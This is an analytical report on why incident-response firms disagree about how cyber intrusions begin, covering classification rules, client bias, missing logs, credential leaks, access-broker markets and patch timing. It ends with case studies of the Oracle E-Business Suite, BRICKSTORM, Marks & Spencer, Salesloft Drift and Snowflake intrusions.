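The figures in the last two rows come from Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026).

Sophos classifies cases by root cause, meaning why the attempt to get in worked, rather than by the method of initial access. For example, if an attacker guesses a password and then logs in to a VPN with it, the method is a valid login but the root cause is brute force. For the previous year, SecurityBrief UK's *Sophos report highlights urgency of active cyber defence* reported that attackers had logged in to VPNs, firewalls and other remote services with valid credentials in 56% of cases, while compromised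 credentials were the root cause in 41%.

Rapid7's category for valid accounts without MFA also mixes a route with a weakness. It is unclear how to classify an attacker who used a valid account and got past MFA by, for example, persuading an employee to approve the login. "Exposed services" has a similar problem, since an attacker who finds a remote-access service open to the internet still needs a password, a flaw or a missing access control to get in.

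Differences in denominators explain little of the gap between Mandiant's and Sophos's exploit shares. Sophos's published percentages work out to 445 identity-related cases and 106 exploit cases out of 661. The other 110 had a different cause or one that investigators could not establish. Excluding all 110 would raise Sophos's exploit share only from 16% to 19%, far below Mandiant's 32%.

The number of cases that begin with a valid login makes a bigger difference. Mandiant attributes 9% of its identified cases to stolen credentials, whereas the corresponding categories at Sophos and Rapid7 account for more than 40%. Without those cases, the exploit shares would be 35% for Mandiant, 28% for Sophos and 44% for Rapid7. Mandiant would no longer have the highest share, so its figure for exploits looks high partly because it sees few intrusions that begin with an unexplained login.

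### Identity attacks

Several firms group different routes as "identity" attacks, so their totals are much larger than the share for any single route. Sophos classes 67% of the root causes in its cases as identity attacks, which include compromised credentials, brute force, phishing, stolen authentication tokens and the abuse of trusted relationships. Palo Alto Networks attributes 65% of initial access to identity attacks. That figure includes phishing, stolen credentials, brute force and insider activity, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026).

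The 65% covers more than stolen passwords, since phishing accounts for 22 points of it. Palo Alto Networks also writes that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. That figure includes what attackers did after they got in, such as misusing an account with too many permissions, so it isn't a share of entry routes.

Applying the Palo Alto grouping to Mandiant's data gives a much lower figure of 32%, the sum of voice phishing, email phishing, stolen credentials and insiders. Adding brute force would raise this to at most 45%, even if it made up the entire "Other" category. The grouping therefore explains some of the difference between the firms' headline figures, but a gap of at least 20 points remains.

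Differences between the cases themselves must account for much of the rest of the gap. In Mandiant's cloud cases, the same four routes add up to 68%, more than double their share of its full caseload. So one firm, using one set of rules, can get very different identity figures depending on which systems the victims use. The cloud can't explain the whole gap, though, because cloud services or other online software featured in about 35% of the Palo Alto investigations.

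### Clients and commercial interests

A response firm sees only the organisations that hire it. More than half of the organisations in the Sophos data have 250 employees or fewer, and 69% of the cases come from customers whose networks Sophos already monitors. Multi-factor authentication was missing or not fully configured in 59% of incidents, so an attacker with a stolen password has a good chance of getting into companies like these.

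Palo Alto Networks has clients ranging from fewer than 50 people to more than 100,000, but it acknowledges that they tend to be larger organisations with more mature security. Among its largest clients, exploits started 26% of intrusions and phishing 17%, whereas the two were equal overall. Palo Alto suggests that big organisations have better email filtering but also more old and unevenly patched systems. Verizon also reports a lower exploit share for small businesses than for its whole sample.

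Attackers' motives also differ between the two sources. Ransomware appears in 13% of Mandiant's investigations and 48% of Verizon's breaches. Mandiant sees a good deal of espionage, and in 2025 espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered, double the share in 2024.

The share of ransomware cases in Mandiant's data has a large effect on the ranking of the smaller routes but almost none on the exploit share. Ransomware makes up an estimated 8% of the cases with an identified route, assuming there are about 360 such cases. If that share were 48% and the routes within each group stayed the same, prior compromise would rise from 10% to about 19%, and voice phishing would fall from 11% to between 6% and 8%. Exploits would fall only from 32% to about 30%, because they are nearly as common in ransomware cases as in the others.

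A firm's statistics can also change when it changes what it sells. Sophos, for instance, recorded four times as many attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal misuses a work email account to steal money. The company suspects the increase came from its new hourly investigations, which made small cases affordable. Most of these small cases involved compromised Microsoft 365 accounts, so the new service alone probably raised the identity share.

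Palo Alto Networks had offered to help customers check whether two particular flaws affected them, including the GlobalProtect flaw in its own software. These requests made both flaws too prominent in the data, so the company corrected for them in some of its analyses. The correction is reasonable, since a customer who asks for a check may not have been attacked, but it means that a vendor decided how much weight to give to attacks on its own firewall. Palo Alto Networks also says that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which makes its percentages less suitable as estimates of what is typical.

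All four firms sell defences against the routes they count. Google sells Mandiant's investigations and threat intelligence. Sophos sells the monitoring service that supplied most of its cases, and reports better outcomes for customers who had it. Palo Alto Networks sells a secure browser for businesses, and its report recommends using one. Rapid7 sells software that finds exposed and unpatched systems, and one of its key findings is that attackers benefit from "unmanaged exposure". Each firm therefore has a reason to choose categories and headlines that suit its products, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

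### Intrusions with no known entry route

Mandiant does not publish how often it failed to find the entry route, but its other figures give a rough limit. It recorded the ATT&CK technique for exploiting an internet-facing application in 27.7% of all its investigations, and exploits were the entry route in 32% of the cases where it identified one. If nearly all of those exploit cases were also labelled with the ATT&CK technique, Mandiant identified the route in at most about 88% of its cases. The true figure is probably lower, because the technique also covers some attacks that Mandiant wouldn't count as exploits.

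The entry route was identified in an estimated 30 of the 54 ransomware cases, which leaves 24 unexplained. Depending on how those 24 began, prior compromise started between 17% and 61% of all the ransomware cases, and exploits started between 15% and 59%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so either route could have been the more common one.

When investigators cannot tell how an attacker got in, a common reason is that the logs no longer exist. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and detailed records of activity on individual computers typically last seven to 30 days. Many intrusions last longer than that. About 12% of all Mandiant's cases went undetected for more than six months. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that an espionage group installed on devices without security monitoring, lasted 393 days on average, so even a year of logs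 would often not go back far enough to show the entry.

Small companies can lose the evidence of an attacker's entry within a week. Sophos found that problems with log retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls kept their logs for seven days by default and others for 24 hours. If an attacker enters through such a firewall and waits ten days before doing anything noticeable, the record of the entry may already be gone.

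Missing logs can also lead investigators to misclassify a case. In 2025, an espionage group exploited a VPN device, copied legitimate credentials from its configuration files and used them to log in to the VPN. The group also deleted traces of the exploit from the device. An investigator who had only the later login records might well classify the case as stolen credentials.

In a phishing case that Sophos describes, a stolen login token still worked nearly a week later without a new MFA prompt. Investigators with only the last few days of logs would have seen valid sessions and no explanation for them.

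The largest category in the Sophos data shows the size of this problem. In 278 of the 661 cases, investigators knew that the attacker had compromised credentials but not how. Confirmed phishing accounts for 42 cases, or 6%. If all 278 had also begun with phishing, its share would be 48%. That is very unlikely, since some of the credentials will have come from infostealers or brokers, but the data don't show where between 6% and 48% the true share lies. The low share for confirmed phishing is therefore poor evidence that phishing is rare.

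### What insurers and regulators can add

A response firm's files contain only organisations that had an incident. An insurer also knows how many of its customers did not have one, and it may have asked all of them about their security before selling them a policy. It can therefore compare how often customers with a particular product or weakness make a claim with the rate for its other customers.

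In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 5,000 customers, and 1,000 of them use a certain type of VPN. It receives 40 claims in a year, 20 from companies with the VPN and 20 from the other 4,000. A response firm that handled the same 40 cases could report only that half of the victims used the VPN. The insurer could report a claim rate of 2% for companies with the VPN and 0.5% for those without it, a fourfold difference.

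Such a comparison still wouldn't prove that the VPN caused the extra claims, because companies that use it may be larger or run older systems in general. The insurer also has to identify the entry route to know how many of the 20 attackers came in through the VPN, since some may have phished an employee instead. Insurers' customers aren't typical of all organisations either, because an insurer may refuse to cover a company without MFA. Claims may also miss smaller losses, because victims have little reason to claim for a loss below their deductible.

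The law obliges organisations to report certain breaches to regulators whichever security company they hire, if any, so these notifications aren't limited to one firm's clients, as each response firm's case files are. However, notification laws usually concern personal data, so they miss many thefts of trade secrets and some attacks that only disrupt operations.

Organisations also tend to notify regulators before their investigations are complete. Under the European Union's data protection law, they normally have 72 hours to do so after becoming aware of a breach of personal data. Forensic work often takes weeks, so the first notification may not identify the entry route. Unless the regulator updates the record when the investigation ends, its statistics will be more reliable on the number of breaches than on how they began.

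## Records of stolen credentials, sold access and exploited flaws

Researchers gather some evidence about entry routes without investigating breaches. They collect stolen passwords from criminal markets, read adverts from brokers who sell access to organisations, scan organisations for unpatched software and send employees fake phishing messages. These records cover many organisations that never had a breach, so they are good evidence of how many opportunities attackers have, but much weaker evidence of which ones attackers use.

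### Passwords in infostealer logs

An infostealer produces a log for each device it infects. *Tracking What Works* (2026) uses 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025, obtained through Flare, a company that monitors criminal websites. The logs included details of the victim's machine, browser history and a list of files. Criminals have also sold access to infected devices one at a time. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) draws on a crawl of Genesis Market from 2019 to 2022. The market showed buyers a victim's country, operating system and partial IP address, along with a price.

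Anyone with the logs can search them for a company's domain name. A match might be an employee's VPN password, or only a customer's login to the company's online shop. The password may have changed since the infection, or it may not be enough to log in if the account uses MFA.

Verizon checked the ransomware victims that gangs had named over two years against records of credential leaks. It found no linked leak within the year for 27% of them. Half of the other 73%, or about 37% of all the victims, had a leak in the 95 days before the gang published their names.

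The headline of Flare's *What Security Leaders Need to Know About the 2026 DBIR* (2026) gives a higher figure, 50% of all ransomware victims, and SOCRadar (2026), another threat-monitoring company, makes the same mistake. The 50% covers only victims with a prior leak, as Help Net Security correctly reports.

Even the 37% doesn't show that leaks lead to ransomware, because leaks are so common. Small organisations in Verizon's data had a median of seven leak events in a year, and larger ones had about 20. If an organisation has *k* leaks at random times in a year, the chance that at least one falls within a given 95-day period is 1 − (270/365)^*k*, which is 45% for two leaks, 60% for three and 88% for seven. Real leaks probably come in clusters, which would lower these chances, but coincidence could still easily produce Verizon's 50%. A better test would compare the victims with similar organisations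 that had not suffered an attack.

The dates are also a problem because Verizon counts back from the day the gang named the victim, which may be weeks after the attacker got in. A password that leaked ten days before the gang named the victim can't have been the way in if the attacker had already been in the network for a month. Verizon also suspects that gangs invent victims fairly often, and in those cases there was no intrusion for a leaked password to explain.

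A leak that came before an intrusion may have had nothing to do with it. An attacker could exploit a flaw in a company's firewall while a salesperson's password is for sale. The evidence would be much stronger if the leaked account were the one the attacker first used and its password still worked at the time, but investigators often can't establish this. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a remote login with no sign of password guessing suggests the attacker knew the password but doesn't prove it. Matching the login to infostealer logs can help, but a match isn't always conclusive and many analysts have no access to the logs.

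Researchers see only the logs that reach the markets and channels they monitor, so the 27% of victims without a linked leak may overstate the share whose credentials were safe. The Snowflake intrusions showed that attackers do get in with stolen credentials, but researchers can't determine from the logs what share of breaches start this way.

### Access for sale

Initial access brokers advertise on criminal forums, where researchers can count their offers. An advert typically names the kind of connection and the rights that come with it. In Verizon's sample of 876 offers over four years, VPN access made up 44% of the known connection types, with remote desktop software close behind. Other counts give VPNs a much smaller share:

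| Source | Offers counted | VPN | Remote desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 876 with a known connection type | 44% | Slightly below VPN |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Offers on three forums | 23.5% | 16.7% |
| Rapid7, 2026 | Adverts on underground forums | 12.8% | 21.2%, plus 11.2% through a web browser |

The 2025 percentages come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Its categories include ordinary and administrator accounts on the victim's network as well as connection types, so the VPN share is lower than it would be if only connection types were counted. Rapid7's 2026 *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports 221 adverts on one forum and 208 on another in six months, so a few busy sellers on either forum could change the ranking.

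None of these percentages is a share of intrusions. Suppose brokers advertise 100 VPN logins and 20 compromised servers, and buyers use ten of each. VPNs would account for 83% of the adverts but only half of the resulting intrusions. In Verizon's own breach data, VPNs were a vector in around 16% of system intrusions, its category for the more complex attacks. That figure includes intrusions by attackers who never bought access.

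An advert for VPN access also doesn't show how the broker got it. The password may have come from an infostealer or a phishing page, or the broker may have exploited the VPN device. Some adverts do show the method. Verizon found offers of access through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Most of these offers appeared two to three years after the flaws became public, so brokers were evidently still finding unpatched servers.

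Rapid7 notes that the most common kinds of access on the forums are also weak points in its own incident response cases, where valid accounts without MFA are the leading category. Ransomware gangs buying from the brokers would explain this overlap, but so would gangs and brokers independently attacking the same badly protected logins.

Verizon puts the median price at about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator account, based on 1,008 and 453 offers respectively. Administrator access costs more because the buyer can skip privilege escalation. Rapid7's 2025 count gives an average price of just over $2,700, although nearly 40% of offers were between $500 and $1,000. A few expensive offers can raise the mean far above the median. For example, if nine offers cost $700 each and a tenth costs $20,700, the median is $700 and the mean is $2,700.

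These are asking prices, so they don't show what buyers paid or whether a particular offer sold. The medians may be low because access is plentiful, or because much of it is poor quality and buyers know it.

Adverts also don't cover access that is passed on privately. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that one group passed access to another in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, which is too short to negotiate a sale on a forum. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, under an existing arrangement.

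The 22 seconds is the time it takes for the second group to receive access, and the group may not act until later. In one of Mandiant's cases, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. Such private partnerships probably also use routes other than those brokers advertise, such as the web compromises behind many of Mandiant's ransomware cases.

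### How long exploited flaws stay open

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains that CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog only if there is clear evidence of active exploitation and clear guidance on how to fix it. US federal civilian agencies then typically have two to three weeks to act. The catalog can miss vulnerabilities used in targeted attacks that nobody has publicly confirmed.

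Verizon used scans of more than 13,000 organisations to measure how quickly they fixed these flaws. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities found in their systems, down from 38% the year before. For another 58%, they patched some of the affected machines but not all, and they left the remaining 16% completely unfixed.

The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon measures from when a scanner detects the flaw until the organisation has patched every affected machine. The median covers 10,597 organisations, about 3,000 fewer than Verizon used to count KEV vulnerabilities per organisation, probably because an organisation needs at least one completed repair to have a time. If so, the median excludes repairs that were never finished, and 43 days is an underestimate.

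Counting individual machines makes patching look faster. In a separate dataset with 527 million detections for 2025, organisations had dealt with 65% within 28 days, down from 73% in 2024. They still did more patching in total, because the number of detections had risen by more than three quarters. The median organisation had 16 different KEV vulnerabilities to fix, compared with 11 in 2024.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports worse figures by type of product. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched, and development tools were the worst. Tenable sells software for finding and prioritising such flaws, and its categories give rarely used types of product as much prominence as very common ones.

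Many of the machines that scanners check sit behind a firewall, so an attacker would need to be inside the network before exploiting them. A flaw on such a machine may help an intruder spread, but it won't normally be how they first get in.

### An average below zero

Mandiant measures time to exploit as the number of days from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation. The figure is positive for n-days first exploited after the patch and negative for zero-days, which are exploited before it. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

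The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploited most of the flaws after a patch existed. For example, if one flaw is exploited 65 days before its patch and four others are exploited 5, 5, 10 and 10 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days but the median is +5 days. A reported average can also be positive when most of the flaws were exploited before a patch existed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a Mandiant analysis of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 in which the average was five days, although 97 of the flaws were zero-days.

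Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, argue for reporting flaws with evidence of exploitation before the patch separately from those where the evidence came after. They looked for public dates for 3,758 exploited flaws and found both an exploitation date and a patch date for only 590. After they removed unreliable or tied dates, the evidence of exploitation came after the patch for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days, and before it for 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

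This doesn't refute Mandiant's estimate, because most of the exploitation dates are the days a catalog listed the flaw, and attackers may have started exploiting it long before. CISA, for example, listed 287 vulnerabilities on the day it launched the KEV catalog. How the evidence is classified matters just as much. In an early version of the data, one automated collector recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

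Recent flaws can also seem to be exploited sooner than they are, because any late exploitation hasn't happened yet. In *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time to exploit falls from around 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 to between 3 and 11 days for those from 2024–2026. The data end on 1 July 2026, so they can't include a delay of 550 days for a flaw published in 2025. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) deals with the equivalent problem in exploitation rates by counting only attacks within a fixed period after publication. The delay may still have shortened a great deal, but a comparison without such a limit exaggerates the change.

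The average combines two different problems for defenders. Patching can't stop an attack that happens before the patch exists, so protection against zero-days depends on measures such as keeping vulnerable servers off the internet. Many attackers arrive later, and patching does stop them. Verizon found exploitation activity over 12 months for 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalog. Nearly half of those 991 had almost daily activity, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024.

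In Verizon's model, based on about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years, the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw again falls by roughly half after 30 days without exploitation. After about a year, it is no higher than for a flaw with no recorded exploitation. A five-year-old flaw that attackers used last week may therefore be more urgent than one from last year that they seem to have abandoned.

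### Click rates in simulated phishing

Many companies send their own employees harmless phishing messages to see who falls for them. Verizon reports a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns, and close to 2% across 35 campaigns that used phone calls or text messages. It describes the difference as a 40% increase, but warns that the phone and text sample is small.

With 35 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 12th-lowest click rate to the 24th-lowest. If the 12th-lowest was under 1.4%, chance could explain the whole difference. The companies that test their staff by phone may also be unusual, since Verizon struggled to find any. The sample is too small to establish that phone and text attacks work 40% better, but it does show that some employees fall for them and that a company can't assume its email training covers them.

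In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), email phishing succeeded 48.3% of the time, text messages 13.3% and phone calls 6.6%, the reverse of Verizon's ranking. The paper attributes some of its low success rates to unconvincing scenarios. Success rates for email and phone are hard to compare unless the two deceptions are equally believable.

A click also doesn't necessarily give an attacker access. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The click rate was 12.5%, about nine times Verizon's median, but only 3% submitted credentials in the tests that asked for them. Even with those credentials, a real attacker might have had to get past MFA.

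Even low rates can be enough for an attacker who contacts many people. If 200 employees each have an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 98%. The difference between the two medians therefore hardly matters in a mass campaign, though it matters more when a caller has time to try only a few people.

Estimating each method's share of breaches from click rates requires knowing how often attackers try it. Verizon reports that large organisations detected a median of 48 text-message attack campaigns a year on employees' mobile devices, and smaller ones detected 12. The count covers only devices that the employer manages, so it misses messages to employees' private phones.

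## Five documented intrusions from entry to damage

Reports on individual intrusions show how an attacker turns a leaked password, an access advert or an unpatched machine into a loss, because investigators reconstruct the attacker's steps in order. Counts of those passwords, adverts and machines don't include this sequence. Neither Verizon nor Mandiant publishes its classification of each victim, so the categories for the five cases below are inferences from their definitions.

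### Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025

On 29 September 2025, executives at many companies began receiving emails from someone claiming to belong to CL0P, an extortion brand that criminals have used since 2020. The sender said he had copied documents from their Oracle E-Business Suite, the software they used for finance and operations. He gave several organisations genuine lists of files from their Oracle systems, although early reports suggested he might be bluffing, according to TechRadar's *Google researchers say Oracle EBR hackers have hit dozens of organizations*.

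Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, traced the intrusions back to the summer:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Suspicious web traffic reaches Oracle servers from an address that the attackers use again in August |
| Later in July | After Oracle's regular security update, someone probably tries to exploit the servers, and some attempts seem to fail |
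| 9 August | Earliest known exploitation |
| 29 September | The extortion emails begin |
| 2 October | Oracle says the attackers may have used flaws that it patched in July |
| 3 October | An exploit for the software appears in a Telegram group |
| 4 October | Oracle releases an emergency patch |
| 11 October | Oracle releases another patch |

The flaw let anyone who could reach the server over the internet run code on it without logging in. That code ran under the application's account, which the attackers then used to look around the machine. The server held the documents they wanted, so they didn't need to spread to other systems, which gave defenders fewer chances to notice them.

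The attackers also benefited because the victims' servers were reachable from the internet and could open connections to it. The attackers' first program used an outgoing connection to fetch more code, so a company that blocked unnecessary outgoing traffic might have stopped the attack even if its server had the flaw. When Ukhanov and colleagues wrote in October, Mandiant had not recovered that code, so part of the route from entry to theft remained unexplained.

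Oracle's statement of 2 October implied that the victims had been slow to patch. Ukhanov and colleagues think the August attacks probably used a zero-day. If so, even a company that installed every update immediately was exposed for eight weeks, from 9 August to 4 October. The researchers found several ways of attacking the software but couldn't tell which of them matched the flaw that Oracle's emergency patch fixed. They also couldn't tell whether the same people were behind the suspicious activity before Oracle's July update and the attempts after it.

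The traces that Mandiant later found on victims' servers point to exploitation, but another early theory would have put the case under credential abuse. CyberMaterial's *Google and Mandiant Uncover Oracle Hack* reports that the security firm Halcyon thought the attackers had probably obtained valid logins by combining hacked email accounts with a weakness in the password reset function.

The attacker did use stolen passwords, but against unrelated organisations. It sent the extortion emails from hundreds, and possibly thousands, of their hacked accounts. The passwords probably came from infostealer logs. Using real accounts helped the messages get past spam filters. Each of these organisations had also suffered an intrusion, and there may have been more of them than there were victims of the Oracle thefts.

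Estimates of the number of Oracle victims have grown from possibly "dozens" in TechRadar to more than 100 in Verizon's report. In October 2025, Google had not formally attributed the campaign to any group, but Mandiant now attributes it to a suspected branch of FIN11, a criminal group with a history of stealing data through zero-days and demanding money weeks later. CrowdStrike, another security company, has moderate confidence that a group it calls GRACEFUL SPIDER was involved, and doesn't rule out that several groups used the flaw.

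Verizon and Mandiant would probably classify the Oracle thefts as exploits. Verizon would also count them as third-party breaches, because the flaw was in a vendor's product.

### BRICKSTORM, an espionage campaign found in 2025

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker lasting control of a machine. Since March 2025, Mandiant has investigated intrusions that used it at US law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from several victims, so the steps it describes did not all happen at each one.

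Investigators could seldom establish how the intruders got in. In at least one case, the intruders exploited a zero-day vulnerability. In others, they were working from edge devices early in the intrusion, but no proof remained of how they had reached those devices. The intruders also ran scripts that removed traces of their entry.

The intrusions lasted 393 days on average, longer than most organisations keep their logs. If the first traces are gone, investigators can only count from the oldest surviving evidence, so some intruders had probably been there even longer.

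The main weakness was that nobody was watching the devices the intruders used. Companies normally install endpoint detection software on laptops and servers to record what programs do and raise an alarm if something looks suspicious. Most firewalls, VPN gateways and similar appliances can't run this software. Companies also often leave these appliances out of their equipment inventories and central logs.

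The intruders typically moved from an appliance to vCenter, a VMware product for managing virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). They logged in with valid credentials, which malware on the appliance had probably captured. Anyone with administrator rights in vCenter can copy a virtual machine. In at least two cases, the intruders copied important servers such as a domain controller, which holds login data for an organisation's Windows accounts. They could then read the files on the copies without switching them on, so the security software installed on them never ran.

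Many of the intruders were after email. They used applications with permission to read every mailbox in the organisation's Microsoft 365 service, and looked at the mail of selected people, including developers, system administrators and people working on matters of interest to the Chinese state. The intruders also downloaded source code from several victims.

The attackers were also hard to remove. At one victim, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation began and set it to stay silent until a date months later. At other victims, they had deleted the program from the affected machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

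Yoder and colleagues don't say how many victims there were. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, which would be about five cases if the estimated total of 412 is right. One long intrusion can skew an average over so few cases. For example, four intrusions of 240 days and one of 1,005 would average 393 days. The reported 393-day average may cover a different set of cases, but without the individual durations it is hard to say what was typical.

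Google's publications differ on who was responsible. Yoder and colleagues name UNC5221 and related groups with suspected links to China. Google uses the prefix UNC for a cluster of activity it has not yet assigned to an established group. Six months later, Mandiant attributed the campaign to UNC6201, whose activity overlaps with UNC5221's. Other researchers treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, which Google disputes. Both publications report a suspected link to China, but the boundaries between the groups are uncertain.

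Verizon and Mandiant would probably both record an exploit for the victim whose attackers used a zero-day. Mandiant would leave the unexplained cases out of its percentages, while Verizon would probably keep them in its sample without assigning them to any of its four routes. Counting four more cases that began with an exploited appliance would raise Mandiant's exploit share by less than one percentage point. The missing evidence matters much more for judging espionage, where attackers often stay in a network for a long time, than for the overall ranking.

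### Marks & Spencer, April 2025

The British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) is unusual among victims because its executives answered questions about the attack in public. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records what the chairman, Archie Norman, and two colleagues told members of the UK Parliament on 8 July, less than three months after the attack.

Norman said that the attackers got in on Thursday 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person whose details they had. He said a third party was also involved in the entry, but didn't name it or explain its part. M&S realised on the afternoon of Saturday 19 April that someone was in its systems, and its crisis team met at ten that evening. It announced the attack on Tuesday 22 April. It first heard directly from the attackers about a week after they got in.

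Most accounts of the case say the attackers deceived a help desk. That is a reasonable inference, though Norman never used the term "help desk" in his evidence. He said the attackers hadn't simply turned up and asked for a new password, which suggests they made a more convincing version of that request. The inference also fits the help-desk campaign that Mandiant attributes to a group called UNC3944, though Mandiant's account doesn't mention M&S.

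A call like this can defeat MFA without any technical attack on it. Help desks have to help employees who have lost both a password and a phone, so their staff can set a new password and register another device. If they do this for an impostor, he gets a working account, and the second proof of identity goes to his own phone. M&S had two-factor authentication, according to Norman.

Norman named two conditions that made M&S vulnerable. About 50,000 people worked on its systems, including contractors, and an attacker needed to succeed with only one of them. Its old and new systems were also closely connected, which made it hard to confine an intruder to one part of the network. The company had trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 over the previous two or three years and doubled its spending. Asked about earlier investment, Norman said he wished M&S had done more, but that it would not necessarily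 have prevented the attack.

Much of the disruption came from the company's response. M&S shut down systems to protect them, and more than half were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Its shops stayed open, though some staff went back to pen and paper. Restoring the systems safely took much longer than shutting them down. According to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026), online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks and click-and-collect for nearly four.

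The attackers also stole customers' names, contact details, dates of birth and order histories. Sharecast News (2026) reports that they did not access any financial details.

M&S estimated that it would lose £300 million of profit, before insurance and other recoveries. Norman put the loss from the closed online business at about £10 million a week. Over seven weeks, that is about £70 million, less than a quarter of the total. The rest must have had other causes, such as food shortages in shops and the slow return to normal trading.

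In its later accounts, M&S recorded £131.3 million of costs connected with the incident and £100 million received from insurers. Adjusted profit before tax, which excludes those costs, fell by about £210 million to £671.4 million in M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). None of these figures is the total cost of the attack, because nobody can know whether profit would have risen or fallen without it.

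The evidence about who attacked M&S is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Norman believed that one party had instigated the attack and had worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation he thought was based in Asia. He mentioned the group name Scattered Spider only to point out that attackers don't sign their letters. There were rumours that the attackers were in the United States and Britain, but he said M&S didn't know. He declined to tell MPs whether M&S had paid a ransom, although the company had told the National Crime Agency.

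The case is a breach in Verizon's terms because the attackers stole customer data, and the first action was probably pretexting. Mandiant would probably classify it as voice phishing if the impersonation took place by phone, even if the attackers deceived a contractor who ran the help desk. But if they first broke into the contractor's own accounts and used those to reach M&S, Mandiant's definition of third-party compromise would fit better.

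### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a sales chat application from the US company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues a token that Drift presents whenever it needs data, without an employee's password or an MFA prompt. Anyone who steals the token can use it in the same way, with whatever permissions the administrator gave Drift.

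Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. According to Google, they used the tokens to steal data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google said that more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

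The theft from each customer was simple by comparison. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC6395, which used ordinary data-export tools to copy large numbers of records. The group then ran automated scanners over the records to find passwords, keys and more tokens. Customer records can contain these secrets because people paste them into support requests, for example when asking for help with a broken connection. One stolen token could therefore lead to more stolen credentials, possibly for unrelated services.

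A customer could have patched all its software, trained its staff and required MFA for every employee, and still have lost its data. The weaknesses were how long the token lasted, what it permitted and how many organisations' tokens one supplier held. Mandiant found similar problems in other 2025 cases. In one, an application that only needed to read logs could also change or delete stored data. Customers can reduce the damage by granting fewer permissions, and some services can tie a token to approved devices or locations so that it doesn't work elsewhere.

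It is still unclear how the attackers first got into the GitHub account. In other cases, Mandiant saw attackers reach a supplier's code through a developer's computer or access token, but that doesn't establish what happened at Salesloft. The total number of later intrusions is also uncertain. Attackers sometimes keep stolen application credentials for a new campaign, so a theft from a customer in August may have led to an incident months later that nobody connected with Drift.

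Mandiant would probably classify the customers' cases as third-party compromise. In Verizon's data, the first action would most naturally be credential abuse, because the attackers used a valid token, and the third-party label would also apply. Salesloft's own case would be classified separately, according to how the attackers got into GitHub.

Verizon's totals can depend heavily on how it counts such a campaign. If it recorded each of the 700 customers as a separate breach that began with credential abuse, the campaign would make up over a quarter of the roughly 2,600 breaches in that category in the 2026 edition. It would count as one breach if Verizon recorded only the break-in at Salesloft. The number recorded is probably between the two, because not every affected customer will have reported a confirmed theft.

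In the 2025 campaign, callers persuaded employees to authorise a doctored application, which gave the attackers much the same access. Mandiant classifies that campaign as voice phishing, however, because the attackers got the approval by deceiving the customer's own staff.

### Snowflake customer accounts, 2024

Snowflake sells a cloud platform on which companies store and analyse data. In April 2024, an attacker began logging in to customers' accounts, copying their databases and demanding money. Mandiant investigated, and by June it and Snowflake had warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included the ticket seller Ticketmaster and the US telephone company AT&T.

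Every case Mandiant had investigated began with a customer's stolen login, usually taken by an infostealer. Mandiant found no evidence for early reports that the attacker had broken into Snowflake itself. Some infections dated back to 2020, so certain passwords had been stolen years earlier and still worked. Several of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for games or pirated software.

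The affected accounts had no MFA or network restrictions, so the attacker could log in from anywhere with just the stolen password. Snowflake accounts often hold large collections of customer data, so he could start copying it almost immediately.

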